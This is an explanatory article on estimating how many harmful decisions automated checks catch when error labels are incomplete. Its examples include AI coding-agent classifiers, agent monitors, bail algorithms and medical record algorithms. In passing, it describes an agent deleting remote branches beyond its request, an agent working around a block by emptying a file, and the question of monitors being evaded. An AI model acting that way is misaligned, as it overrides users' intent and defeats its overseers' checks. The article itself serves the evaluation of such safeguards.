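# Estimating how many harmful decisions an automated intervention catches when error labels are incomplete or uncertain

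## What a catch rate is and why its denominator is unknown

The catch rate of an automated intervention is the share of harmful decisions that it stops. Medical statisticians call this sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. An intervention here is any automated check that can block a decision, flag it or escalate it to a person. Social media platforms run such checks on posts. Clinical researchers run algorithms over patient records to find people with a given disease. Developers of AI agents (programs in which a language model runs commands, edits files and calls other software with little supervision) put a check between the agent and the computer.

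Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a check of this kind called auto mode. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, riskier commands go to a classifier, a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether the latest command may run. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the local ones, and the deletion was irreversible.

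That command is a harmful decision, meaning one that the intervention should stop under a stated rule, whether or not anyone notices the damage. The rule need not be universal. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) judge a platform's content moderation against the platform's own fixed policy and make no claims about right and wrong beyond it.

A decision is harmful or harmless, and the intervention blocks it or allows it, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, an agent makes 100,000 decisions. The intervention blocks 500, and reviewers read all of those and find that 400 were harmful. The other 99,500 go through, and nobody labels them.

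| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 400 (caught) | 100 (false alarms) | 500 |
| Allowed | unknown (missed) | unknown (rightly allowed) | 99,500 |

The catch rate is caught / (caught + missed), here 400 / (400 + missed). *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four cells for algorithms that search patient records, with the usual names of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Every standard measure of performance can be calculated from these four counts. In the example, only the counts in the top row are known.

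Let *e* stand for the harmful share of the allowed decisions. The catch rate is then 400 / (400 + 99,500 × *e*), and it depends heavily on *e*:

| Harmful share of allowed decisions | Misses | Catch rate | Accuracy (share of all decisions handled correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 498 | 45% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 995 | 29% | 98.9% |

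The intervention's log shows 500 blocks and 99,500 passes in every row. From the third row to the fourth, four more of every thousand decisions are harmful, all among those nobody reviewed, and the catch rate falls by almost half. Accuracy hardly changes because harmless decisions far outnumber harmful ones.

Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence call the counterpart of *e* elusion, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population. The organisers of the TREC Legal Track, a public trial of search methods for this work, first assumed that the competing teams would together find nearly all the relevant documents. But all the teams could overlook the same ones. According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), reading the whole "discard pile" was infeasible, so the organisers sampled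 the documents that every team had classed as irrelevant.

Most evaluators have a strong practical reason not to review the allowed decisions, which far outnumber the flagged ones. In studies of patient records, according to Tang and colleagues, investigators often review every flagged patient but only some of the unflagged ones, or none. Many then leave sensitivity out of their results or estimate it from a small convenience sample. Reviewing allowed decisions takes even more work when misses are rare. At *e* = 0.1%, a reviewer must read about 1,000 allowed decisions to find one miss. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns automated searches of agent transcripts for rule violations, adds that violations should be expected to be rare, since somebody would presumably have noticed a common one already.

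Counting every unlabeled decision as harmless gives the catch rate in the top row of the table, 100%. Software can do this without anyone choosing it. In *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations with many AI agents, a model scored the agents' actions in batches of 50. When a scoring request failed, the software recorded the whole batch as free of violations. Two of the runs each lost the scores for four batches, or up to 200 actions per run.

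### Figures that resemble a catch rate

Precision is the share of stopped decisions that were harmful, 400 of 500 in the example, or 80%. It equals the catch rate in the row where *e* is 0.1% only by coincidence. If *e* is 0.5%, precision is still 80% but the catch rate is 45%. Precision needs labels only for what the intervention stopped, which partly explains why platforms typically report it. Recall requires somebody to find violations among the items left up, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The European Union's reporting template for platforms asks for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", although recall cannot be calculated from removed content alone.

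The share of decisions blocked, 0.5% in the example, is also different from the catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two figures that illustrate the difference. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial. Anthropic offered this as evidence that the check was useful, but it shows only that the check blocks actions. False alarms raise the figure just as catches do, and a better-behaved agent lowers it. The other figure comes from a controlled study that showed testers 1,053 planted commands, all clearly dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. This 89% is a catch rate because the evaluators knew the denominator, but it applies only to planted commands.

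Harm prevented is harder to measure than either. A catch rate gives a deleted scratch file the same weight as a deleted production database if the rule forbids both. Anthropic graded severity in a separate analysis of real sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages measure harm that got through, not harm that the check stopped. The lower figure for auto mode could reflect a good classifier or users bringing less dangerous work to that mode.

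### What counts as one decision

Even with perfect labels, the catch rate depends on the unit of counting. Auto mode's classifier classifies single actions, and several shell commands joined into one line count as one action, no matter how many deletions they contain. Other evaluators count whole sessions or distinct incidents.

In the version of the example with 100 misses, the catch rate per decision is 80%. Suppose the agent attempts each forbidden command four times before it gives up, so that the 400 catches come from only 100 sessions. If the misses are in 100 other sessions, one in each, the intervention raised an alarm in 100 of 200 harmful sessions, and the catch rate per session is 50%. If the misses are in the same sessions as the catches, every harmful session contains an alarm and the catch rate per session is 100%, even though 100 harmful commands ran.

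Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) count catches by session in *DreamGuard*, which presents a check that scores each step an agent proposes and passes, holds or blocks it. The "safety rate" is the share of unsafe sessions in which the check intervenes at least once before the session ends. An intervention counts even if it comes at a harmless early step or after the damage. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the share of unsafe sessions in which the first intervention comes strictly before the first hazardous step. On ASSE-Security, a set of test cases about data leaks, credential abuse and similar attacks, the safety rate is 77.2% and the stricter figure is 34.8%.

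The stricter figure is too strict for a catch rate because it excludes blocks at the hazardous step itself, which also prevent the hazard. The share of sessions with an alarm in time, at the hazardous step or earlier, must lie between the two figures, though only roughly, because Lin and colleagues dropped sessions without a clear hazardous step from the timing analysis. The choice of figure also changes how the checks rank. TRACES, a rival check, has a lower safety rate than DreamGuard on these cases (72.8%) but intervenes before the hazard more often (in 48.4% of unsafe sessions). PolicyGuard, another rival, has the highest safety rate in the comparison (85.1%) but intervenes before the hazard in 6.0% of unsafe sessions.

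A session-level rate is also easy to inflate. When Lin and colleagues removed one stage of DreamGuard's training, the safety rate rose to 100%, but the check also raised alarms in 92% of safe sessions.

In a live test of DreamGuard, an agent worked through 48 unsafe cases. Its safety rate was 18.75% (nine cases) without any guardrail and 72.92% (35 cases) with DreamGuard. The nine cases presumably ended safely for some other reason, such as a refusal by the agent. DreamGuard therefore added 26 safe cases, a gain of 54 percentage points, and treating the full 72.92% as harm prevented would overstate its contribution.

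Another choice is whether to count all decisions or only those that reach the classifier. In legal search, *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) defines recall as the share of relevant documents in the entire collection that the overall effort retrieves. The same distinction matters for auto mode because read-only tools and file edits inside the project folder skip its classifier. A harmful edit there counts as a miss for the system but is excluded from the classifier's own rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test in which the miss rate was 81.0% over all actions that changed something and 70.3% over those that the classifier evaluated.

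Retries make it harder to decide what counts as a catch. After a block, auto mode gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer path. It stops the agent and turns to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The second attempt is often harmless. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of an approval check that reads a report of each command's effects, the check blocked a database update that would also have dropped three tables. This block was clearly a catch, since the agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

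Suppose an intervention blocks an agent from deleting a file with a shell command, and the agent then empties the file with an edit. If we count attempts, there is one catch and one miss, so the catch rate is 50%. If we count only the first command, the rate is 100%. If we count incidents, it is 0%, because the file's contents are gone. Counting incidents is better when the rule forbids an outcome. All attempts at the same outcome then form one case, which counts as caught only if the outcome never happens.

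A similar gap can arise within a single decision when the intervention tries to correct it instead of blocking it. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, adjust a language model's internal activations as it chooses an action. One experiment targeted the error of calling a tool for a request that the model should have recognised as unanswerable. Qwen3-8B made this error 87 times. Someone could report any of three percentages as a catch rate: the detector flagged 82.8% of the errors, the adjustment moved the model off the wrong action in 59.8%, and the model reached the right action in 43.7%.

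### How labels fail

The reference label, the verdict that an evaluation treats as the truth, can fail in four ways.

- Nobody may have sought it: Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in 2026 for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, overlooked a set of transcripts, and later found a fourth incident there.
- Reviewers may have sought it only for some decisions, as with the 52 real dangerous actions on which Anthropic first tested auto mode, all from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and such selection can bias the rate.
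- The label may exist and be uncertain, since two annotators of the ASSE-Security sessions agreed on the exact first hazardous step only 79.6% of the time.
- Or the intervention itself may have removed the evidence, because a blocked command has no consequences to inspect, and reviewers of the 400 catches in the example had to judge what each command would have done.

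## How selective checking biases the catch rate

Suppose reviewers in the running example also read a random sample of 2,000 of the 99,500 allowed decisions and find two harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Allowed | 2 | 1,998 | 97,500 | 99,500 |

An evaluator who counts only the reviewed decisions gets a catch rate of 400 / 402, or 99.5%. But the two misses come from reviewing only 2,000 of the 99,500 allowed decisions. Scaling them up to all the allowed decisions gives 2 × 99,500 / 2,000 = 99.5 misses, and the catch rate drops to 400 / 499.5, or about 80%.

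Statisticians call it partial verification when only some decisions get a reference label and the chance of getting one depends on the intervention's verdict. Ignoring this causes partial verification bias. Medicine has long had this problem because the definitive examination is often expensive or invasive. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, cites a prostate cancer study in which investigators recommended a biopsy only to men with a raised blood marker or an abnormal rectal examination, so cancers in the other men could easily go uncounted.

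The size of the bias depends on how unevenly reviewers read the two groups. Let *v*₁ be the share of stopped decisions that they read and *v*₀ the share of allowed ones. On average, the reviewed decisions then contain *v*₁ × caught and *v*₀ × missed, so that

caught / missed (among reviewed) = (*v*₁ / *v*₀) × caught / missed (among all).

In the example, *v*₁ is 1 and *v*₀ is about 0.02, so a true ratio of about 4 to 1 appears as 200 to 1. The bias disappears if reviewers read the same share of both groups. The next table shows how the uncorrected figure changes as reviewers read more of the allowed decisions, assuming 100 misses in all.

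| Allowed decisions read | Misses found, on average | Uncorrected catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 99.5% |
| 9,950 | 10 | 97.6% |
| 49,750 | 50 | 88.9% |
| 99,500 | 100 | 80% |

A team that reviews more thoroughly will therefore see its uncorrected catch rate fall, even though the intervention has not changed.

The same mistake makes false alarms look too common. In the example, the intervention stopped 100 of the 2,098 reviewed harmless decisions, or 4.8%, but it stopped only about 0.1% of all harmless decisions. Precision is unaffected because it uses only the stopped decisions. The estimated harmful share of the allowed decisions is also unaffected here because reviewers checked a random sample of them.

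### Weighting the reviewed decisions

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It starts from Bayes' rule, which turns the catch rate into quantities that an evaluator can estimate:

P(stopped | harmful) = P(harmful | stopped) P(stopped) / [P(harmful | stopped) P(stopped) + P(harmful | allowed) P(allowed)]

In the log, P(stopped) = 0.005 and P(allowed) = 0.995. Among the reviewed decisions, 400 of the 500 stopped ones were harmful (0.8), as were 2 of the 2,000 allowed ones (0.001). Harmful stopped decisions therefore make up 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 of all decisions, and harmful allowed decisions make up 0.995 × 0.001 = 0.000995. The catch rate is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.000995), or 80.1%.

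Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer. It weights each reviewed decision by one divided by its chance of review. A stopped decision was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. An allowed decision had a 2,000 in 99,500 chance of review, so each reviewed one counts 49.75 times, and the two misses count as 99.5.

Weighting is convenient when reviewers check a larger share of some allowed decisions than of others. Suppose 9,500 of the allowed commands touch production systems, and reviewers read half of those but only one in twenty of the other 90,000. They find 40 harmful commands in the production group and one elsewhere. With weights of 2 and 20, the estimate is 40 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 100 misses, and the catch rate is again 80%. An evaluator who scaled up all 41 misses by the same factor would get 441 misses and a catch rate of 48%. The simple Begg and Greenes formula produces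 the same error because it uses only the verdict. Applying it within each type of command and then adding up the results corrects this. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that when doctors refer patients partly for reasons other than the test result, the bias also affects the test's predictive values, which correspond to precision and to the harmless share among allowed decisions.

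An evaluator who did not choose the reviewed cases has to estimate each one's chance of review from recorded facts, typically with a regression model. If that model is wrong, so are the weights based on it. Another method predicts the missing labels, and it fails if the model of harm is wrong. Alonzo recommends a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines both models and works if either one is right. An evaluator who draws the audit sample needs neither model, because the chance of review is already known. Tang and colleagues, for example, review every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest, then weight by the known sampling fraction.

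The correction can be very large. Alonzo reworks a study of 487 emergency patients who took stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for narrowed heart arteries. Doctors checked the diagnosis with coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray test, in only 78 of them, including 62.5% of the patients with a positive ultrasound test and 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the 78, the ultrasound test had detected 43 of 58 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 74.1%. The Begg and Greenes formula lowers this to 24.0%. Of the 28 test-negative patients who had an angiography, 15 were diseased, and the formula makes the strong assumption that the same proportion of the 379 who did not have one were diseased too. If doctors sent those 28 because their symptoms looked worrying, the other 379 were probably healthier, which would make 24.0% too low.

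Heart scans of 2,688 patients, only 471 of whom had an angiography, give a less extreme result. Arifin and Yusof (2022) use these scans to compare several corrections in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

| Method | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Verified patients only | 97.5% |
| Begg and Greenes | 81.9% |
| Begg and Greenes, allowing for age group | 84.0% |
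| Model in which the chance of verification may depend on the disease itself | 71.2% |

The scan missed only five of the verified patients, so the corrected figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 68% to 93%. Unlike the two rows above it, the last row drops an assumption about why some patients lack a label.

### When noticed harm supplies the labels

That assumption is that labels are missing at random. It allows reviewers to choose very unevenly, as long as their choice depends only on recorded facts such as the verdict or the type of command. Among decisions that share those facts, a harmful one and a harmless one must be equally likely to get a label. In symbols:

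P(harmful | recorded facts, reviewed) = P(harmful | recorded facts)

A random audit satisfies this by construction, provided that reviewers reach a verdict on every decision they draw.

The assumption fails when labels come from people who report the harm they notice. Suppose nobody audits the allowed decisions in the example, but users complain about 50 of them, and 20 of those are truly harmful. Counting only labelled decisions gives a catch rate of 400 / 420, or 95%. The Begg and Greenes formula applies the rate of 20 in 50 to all allowed decisions, which gives 39,800 misses and a catch rate of 1%. If there are really 100 misses, the true catch rate is 80%, so the corrected estimate is much further off than the uncorrected one. Each reported harm should count as five, because users reported one in five, but an evaluator could learn this only by finding the other 80. Zhou's 1993 extension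 requires knowing how much more likely harmful decisions are to be labelled than harmless ones. Evaluators rarely know this, so they try a range of values.

People may notice few harmful commands. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, testers refused only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were working on an artificial project, and developers might take more care with their own code. Still, if labels come from user denials, a harmful command late in a long session is much less likely to be labeled than one near the start. An evaluator can weight for session length because the log records it, but not for unrecorded factors that made a command easy to overlook.

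OpenAI said in March 2026 that a monitor of its internal coding agents had flagged everything that employees had independently reported, along with further misbehaviour. The monitor, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' reasoning and actions in 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Its relative catch rate, the share of cases found by another source that it also flagged, was therefore 100%. This equals the actual catch rate only if the monitor is equally good at flagging harms that nobody noticed. That is doubtful, because harms that are obvious to employees, such as a deleted folder, are probably obvious to a model too. In Anthropic's study, for example, auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers had refused, compared with 89% of all the planted commands.

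Critics of OpenAI's claim objected that employee reports are a low bar and asked how the monitor would do against attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher replied that the agents would have to come up with such attacks themselves, and that the monitor would probably see the planning, since the agents' reasoning is readable for now. This reply is reasonable for deliberate evasion, but it does not cover an agent that oversteps by mistake in a way that neither the monitor nor the employees recognise. To estimate a catch rate, OpenAI would need labels for a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag.

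Selection also affects Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which measures severe unrequested harm that got through (6.3% with manual approval, 2.4% in auto mode) rather than a catch rate. The sessions date from May and June 2026, and all came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level of severity.

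The denominator of each share is the number of flagged sessions, which can differ between manual and auto mode for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 63 sessions in each contained severe unrequested harm, and the safety pipeline flagged all of them. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. This could happen if, say, a denied command made a flag more likely. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of a real advantage of auto mode.

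### Outcomes that the block itself hides

Reviewers can fix partial verification by reading a random sample of the allowed decisions. Stopped decisions pose a different problem because their consequences never happen. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term usually credited to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their main example, also used in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can see whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk-scoring tools try to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds an example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only in cases that officials chose to investigate.

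How much the problem matters for an AI agent depends on what the rule forbids. If the rule forbids an act, such as deleting remote branches without being asked, reviewers can compare the command with the request and don't need to know the outcome. If it forbids a result, such as losing work that exists nowhere else, they have to guess what the command would have done. Suppose 40 of the 400 catches would have been harmless because copies existed. The catch rate then falls from 80.1% to 360 / 459.5, or 78.3%. The change is small because those 40 cases are removed from both the numerator and the denominator. If half of the 400 would have been harmless, the catch rate falls to 67%.

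Sometimes evaluators can only guess the true outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where some patients' outcomes are never observed. It applies the standard measures to patients whose outcomes are certain and relies on experts' guesses for the others.

Weighting often fails here because it divides by the chance that an outcome is visible, and that chance is zero for any kind of command the intervention always blocks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates only when labels are missing at random and there is "strict overlap", meaning every kind of case has some real chance of release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*,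 argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when every relevant fact is recorded.

Human decision-makers complicate evaluation further because they may act on information that appears in no data set. A judge, for example, may react to something in the courtroom that also predicts the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors makes evaluations misleading. Automated checks are easier to evaluate in this respect because a developer can log everything the classifier read.

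### Letting some blocked decisions through

The most direct remedy is to release a random sample of blocked commands and see what they do. Suppose that 300 of the 500 blocked commands affect only scratch folders. The operator releases 30 of these at random, and 21 of them (70%) do minor damage that blocking would have prevented, so about 210 of the 300 were real catches. The other 200 commands are too dangerous to release, so the operator still doesn't know how many of them were real catches and has no good reason to assume that the same 70% applies.

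When experiments aren't possible, differences between decision-makers may help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on bail studies in which courts assign cases to judges roughly at random and some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so researchers can observe their outcomes. A developer could create the same situation by randomly assigning sessions to a strict and a lenient version of a classifier.

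The outcomes of commands that both versions block would remain unknown. An evaluator could fill this gap by treating agreement between the versions as a sign that a command is harmful, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues use consistent expert decisions to supply missing labels. This is risky for a catch rate because, if both versions wrongly block the same harmless commands, the evaluator would count those false alarms as catches.

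### Randomising who gets the advice

In many settings a person makes the final decision and the automated system only gives advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, selected at random, a judge received an algorithm's recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge decided the rest alone.

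The evaluators can count the misses in each group, which are defendants whom the judge released on a signature and who then missed court or committed a new crime. They cannot observe how many defendants with cash bail would have done so had they been released the same way. But because cases were randomly assigned to come with advice, the share of defendants who would behave well after release is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. If advice leads the judge to release one more harmless defendant per hundred cases, it must also lead to one fewer unnecessary bail order per hundred. The evaluators can therefore measure the difference in wrong decisions between the groups, but not the total in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate in the first 12 months of data.

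This design does not give a catch rate. Suppose each group has 10,000 cases, and the reviewer misses 60 harmful cases when working alone and 40 with advice. The advice led to 20 more catches. If each group had 100 harmful cases, the catch rate rose from 40% to 60%. If each had 1,000, it rose from 94% to 96%. The experiment cannot show which is true, because the reviewer in both groups blocks some cases whose outcomes stay hidden.

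An evaluator could close this gap by adding a group in which nothing gets blocked. If 50 of 10,000 unguarded sessions end in harm and only 10 of 10,000 guarded ones do, the intervention prevented harm in about 80% of the sessions that would otherwise have ended badly. The evaluator would have to randomise whole sessions rather than single commands, because the method assumes that the treatment of one case does not affect another, and a blocked agent changes what it tries next. An unguarded group also means accepting real harm, unless the sessions run somewhere damage does not matter.

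### Running the command before deciding

The approval check in *Shall We Approve?*, called Caper, makes part of the hidden outcome visible. Before each shell command, it saves the state of the container, a closed-off copy of the working environment with no network access. It then runs the command and records what happens. A second model reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to allow the command. If it does, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the saved state.

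The report covers lasting changes to files, text the command printed, reads of credentials and other protected files, and attempts to connect to the network. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. For a connection attempt, it lists the destination and the files the same process had already read. A reviewer who later labels the block can therefore see what the command did to the container instead of guessing.

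*Shall We Approve?* describes an experiment with 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroys a file, each paired with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the approving model saw only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The figure was the same when a model was asked to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to. With the observed effects, the check blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins, and it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Reviewers who label blocked commands from their text alone may well make similar mistakes and count many harmless commands as catches.

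Observation in a container also has gaps. With the network off, a data leak appears only as a failed connection, and a program that stops there never reaches its later steps. Leaving the network on would reveal more, but rollback could not recall data that had already left the container. The record also covers only one run, so it can miss harm that depends on timing or chance, or that a program postpones because it has detected the sandbox. The report lists effects but doesn't show whether the user wanted them. The user may have asked for a folder to be deleted, for example, so a person or a model still has to compare the effects with the request.

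## Auditing a random sample of what was allowed

In the running example, the estimate of about 100 misses depends on just two harmful decisions that reviewers found in a random sample of 2,000. Another random sample of the same size could easily have contained none, or four, so the 80% catch rate needs an interval around it.

Tang and colleagues derive one for the design in which reviewers read every flagged case and a simple random sample of the rest. They treat the log as a fixed list with a fixed but unknown number of misses, so the only randomness comes from which allowed decisions the evaluator happens to draw. Let *a* be the number of catches, *N* the number of allowed decisions, *m* the number of those that reviewers read, and *c* the misses they find. Then

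estimated misses = *N* × *c* / *m*

estimated catch rate = *a* / (*a* + estimated misses)

With *a* = 400, *N* = 99,500, *m* = 2,000 and *c* = 2, this gives the familiar 99.5 misses and a catch rate of 80%. The estimated number of misses has the variance

*N*² × (1 − *m*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m* − 1), where *p* = *c*/*m*.

The factor 1 − *m*/*N* is the finite-population correction. It shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole list, because an estimate based on every item has no sampling error. Here reviewers have read only 2% of the list, so the correction hardly matters. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 70 misses, on an estimate of 99.5.

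Adding and subtracting two standard errors could put the upper end of the interval above 100%. Tang and colleagues avoid this by working with the logit, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the catch rate to the miss rate. In this design, that ratio is catches divided by estimated misses, and the standard error of its logarithm is 70 / 99.5, or 0.70. The 95% interval on the logit scale is ln(400 / 99.5) ± 1.96 × 0.70, or 0.02 to 2.76. This corresponds to a catch rate between 50% and 94%.

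That formula is only a rough approximation when reviewers find just two misses. An exact binomial interval gives the range of totals compatible with the sample, which here is roughly 12 to 359 misses. If the log contained 359 misses, a sample of 2,000 would include two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if it contained 12, the sample would include two or more only 2.5% of the time. The catch rate is therefore between 53% and 97%, so a developer with this audit cannot tell whether the check misses nearly half of the harmful decisions or one in thirty.

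### Choosing the size of the audit

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many misses reviewers find, so audits of rare harms need large samples. Tang and colleagues suggest that investigators set a target half-width before they start, guess the share of misses, calculate the projected half-width for several sample sizes, and choose the smallest size that meets the target. The table shows these projections for the running example, assuming that 0.1% of allowed decisions are harmful.

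| Allowed decisions read | Misses expected in the sample | Projected half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 22 points |
| 5,000 | 5 | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 points |
| 20,000 | 20 | 6 points |
| 30,000 | 30 | 5 points |

Tang and colleagues get their initial guess by adding up the algorithm's predicted probabilities for the unflagged patients. This is convenient, but an overconfident algorithm will predict too few misses. The planned audit will then give a wider interval than the investigators expected.

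The method was tested on simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients whose true status was known. The simulations varied the prevalence of the disease, the accuracy of the algorithm, the number of unflagged patients reviewed (150, 275 or 400) and other settings, which gave 162 scenarios with 2,000 runs each. Counting only the reviewed patients, without weights, overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points on average. Scaling up the misses cut the bias to half a point. The 95% intervals then contained the true sensitivity about 96% of the time, but they were still 23 points wide on average.

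Tang and colleagues also applied the method to 3,336 breast cancer patients at Duke University's health system. An algorithm called RECUR uses diagnosis codes, procedure codes and similar data to detect whether the cancer has returned. Reviewers had read all 3,336 charts, so Tang and colleagues could draw 500 separate audit samples from the same cohort and compare the estimate from each with the result of the full review. Later endpoints include fewer patients because fewer had long enough follow-up.

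| Recurrence within | Patients | Unflagged charts read | True sensitivity | Average estimate | Middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 45% to 87% |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 49% to 94% |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 56% to 85% |

The intervals contained the true value in 97% to 98% of the audits, so they don't understate the uncertainty. But a single audit at three years could have produced a sensitivity estimate anywhere from 45% to 87%. At that endpoint, the algorithm missed about 40 of the 108 recurrences. These missed cases were among some 2,370 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 contains about two of them on average. The running example has the same problem.

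The method also relies on reviewers reading the cases drawn and labelling them correctly. In one stress test, Tang and colleagues made patients with the disease slightly more likely to be reviewed than others in the same risk group, with an odds ratio of 1.2. Estimated sensitivity fell, and the intervals missed the true value more often. Reviewers of agent logs could cause the same error by skipping a dull command that was drawn and reading a more suspicious one nearby instead.

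### When reviewers find no misses

With 100 misses in the log, a random sample of 2,000 contains none of them about 13% of the time, and the estimated catch rate is then 100%. One miss in the sample gives an estimate of 89%, two give 80% and three give 73%, with no values in between possible.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search systems a perverse incentive to use smaller samples, which are less likely to contain a miss. If the team in the example read 500 allowed decisions instead of 2,000, it would have a 60% chance of finding no misses and could then report a perfect score.

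Small samples also bias the estimate upwards on average. Webber gives the example of a search that retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its true recall is 25%. If assessors read 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the average estimate is 31%. The bias arises because the estimated number of misses is in the denominator, so underestimating it raises the rate more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers the rate. In the running example, the bias is only about 1.5 percentage points, much less than the sampling error.

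Webber compared several intervals and found that the usual one, based on a symmetrical bell curve, often contained the true recall less frequently than it should. He recommends a Bayesian interval, which starts from a weak prior assumption about the share of relevant documents in each group and updates it with the sample. A computer then draws many plausible totals for both groups and calculates the recall for each pair. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. When the sample contains no misses, the estimated recall is 100%, but the interval still includes values below 100%.

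If a sample contains no misses, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the share of allowed decisions that are harmful. If that share is *p*, a sample of *n* contains no misses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if reviewers read 3,000 allowed decisions and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% are harmful. That means at most about 100 misses among 99,500 allowed decisions, and a catch rate of at least 80%.

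For samples without misses, Tang and colleagues use a stricter version of this bound. They take the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error rather than 5%, and they account for the size of the list. For the same 3,000 clean reviews, their upper bound is 120 misses in the whole list, which lowers the guaranteed catch rate to 77%.

The catch rate that a clean audit guarantees also depends on the number of catches. If the intervention had stopped only 40 harmful decisions instead of 400, the same 3,000 reviews would guarantee a catch rate of only 29%, because the 100 possible misses would outnumber the catches. To claim a catch rate of at least 95% with 400 catches, a developer must rule out more than 21 misses, which by the rule of three takes about 14,000 reviews with no misses.

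### Reading suspicious decisions more often

Most of those reviews go to commands that are plainly harmless. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how badly simple random sampling suits this problem. If an evaluator samples the whole log, the number of labels needed to estimate a catch rate *R* with precision *w* is proportional to

*R*(1 − *R*) / (*w*² × ε),

where ε is the harmful share of all decisions. When harm becomes ten times rarer, the evaluator needs ten times as many labels. The corresponding formula for accuracy has no ε in it, so a few hundred labels may pin down the accuracy of a check whose catch rate remains almost unknown.

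An evaluator can estimate the number of misses more precisely by sampling more heavily from the allowed decisions that are more likely to be harmful. Many classifiers produce a risk score and block everything above a threshold, so the allowed decisions have scores too. Suppose 9,500 of them scored just below the threshold and include 80 of the 100 misses, while the other 90,000 scored lower and include 20. The evaluator can sample the first group at a higher rate, then weight each miss found by the inverse of its group's sampling rate.

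A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the most precise way to divide a fixed number of reviews. The number for each group should be proportional to

*N*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)),

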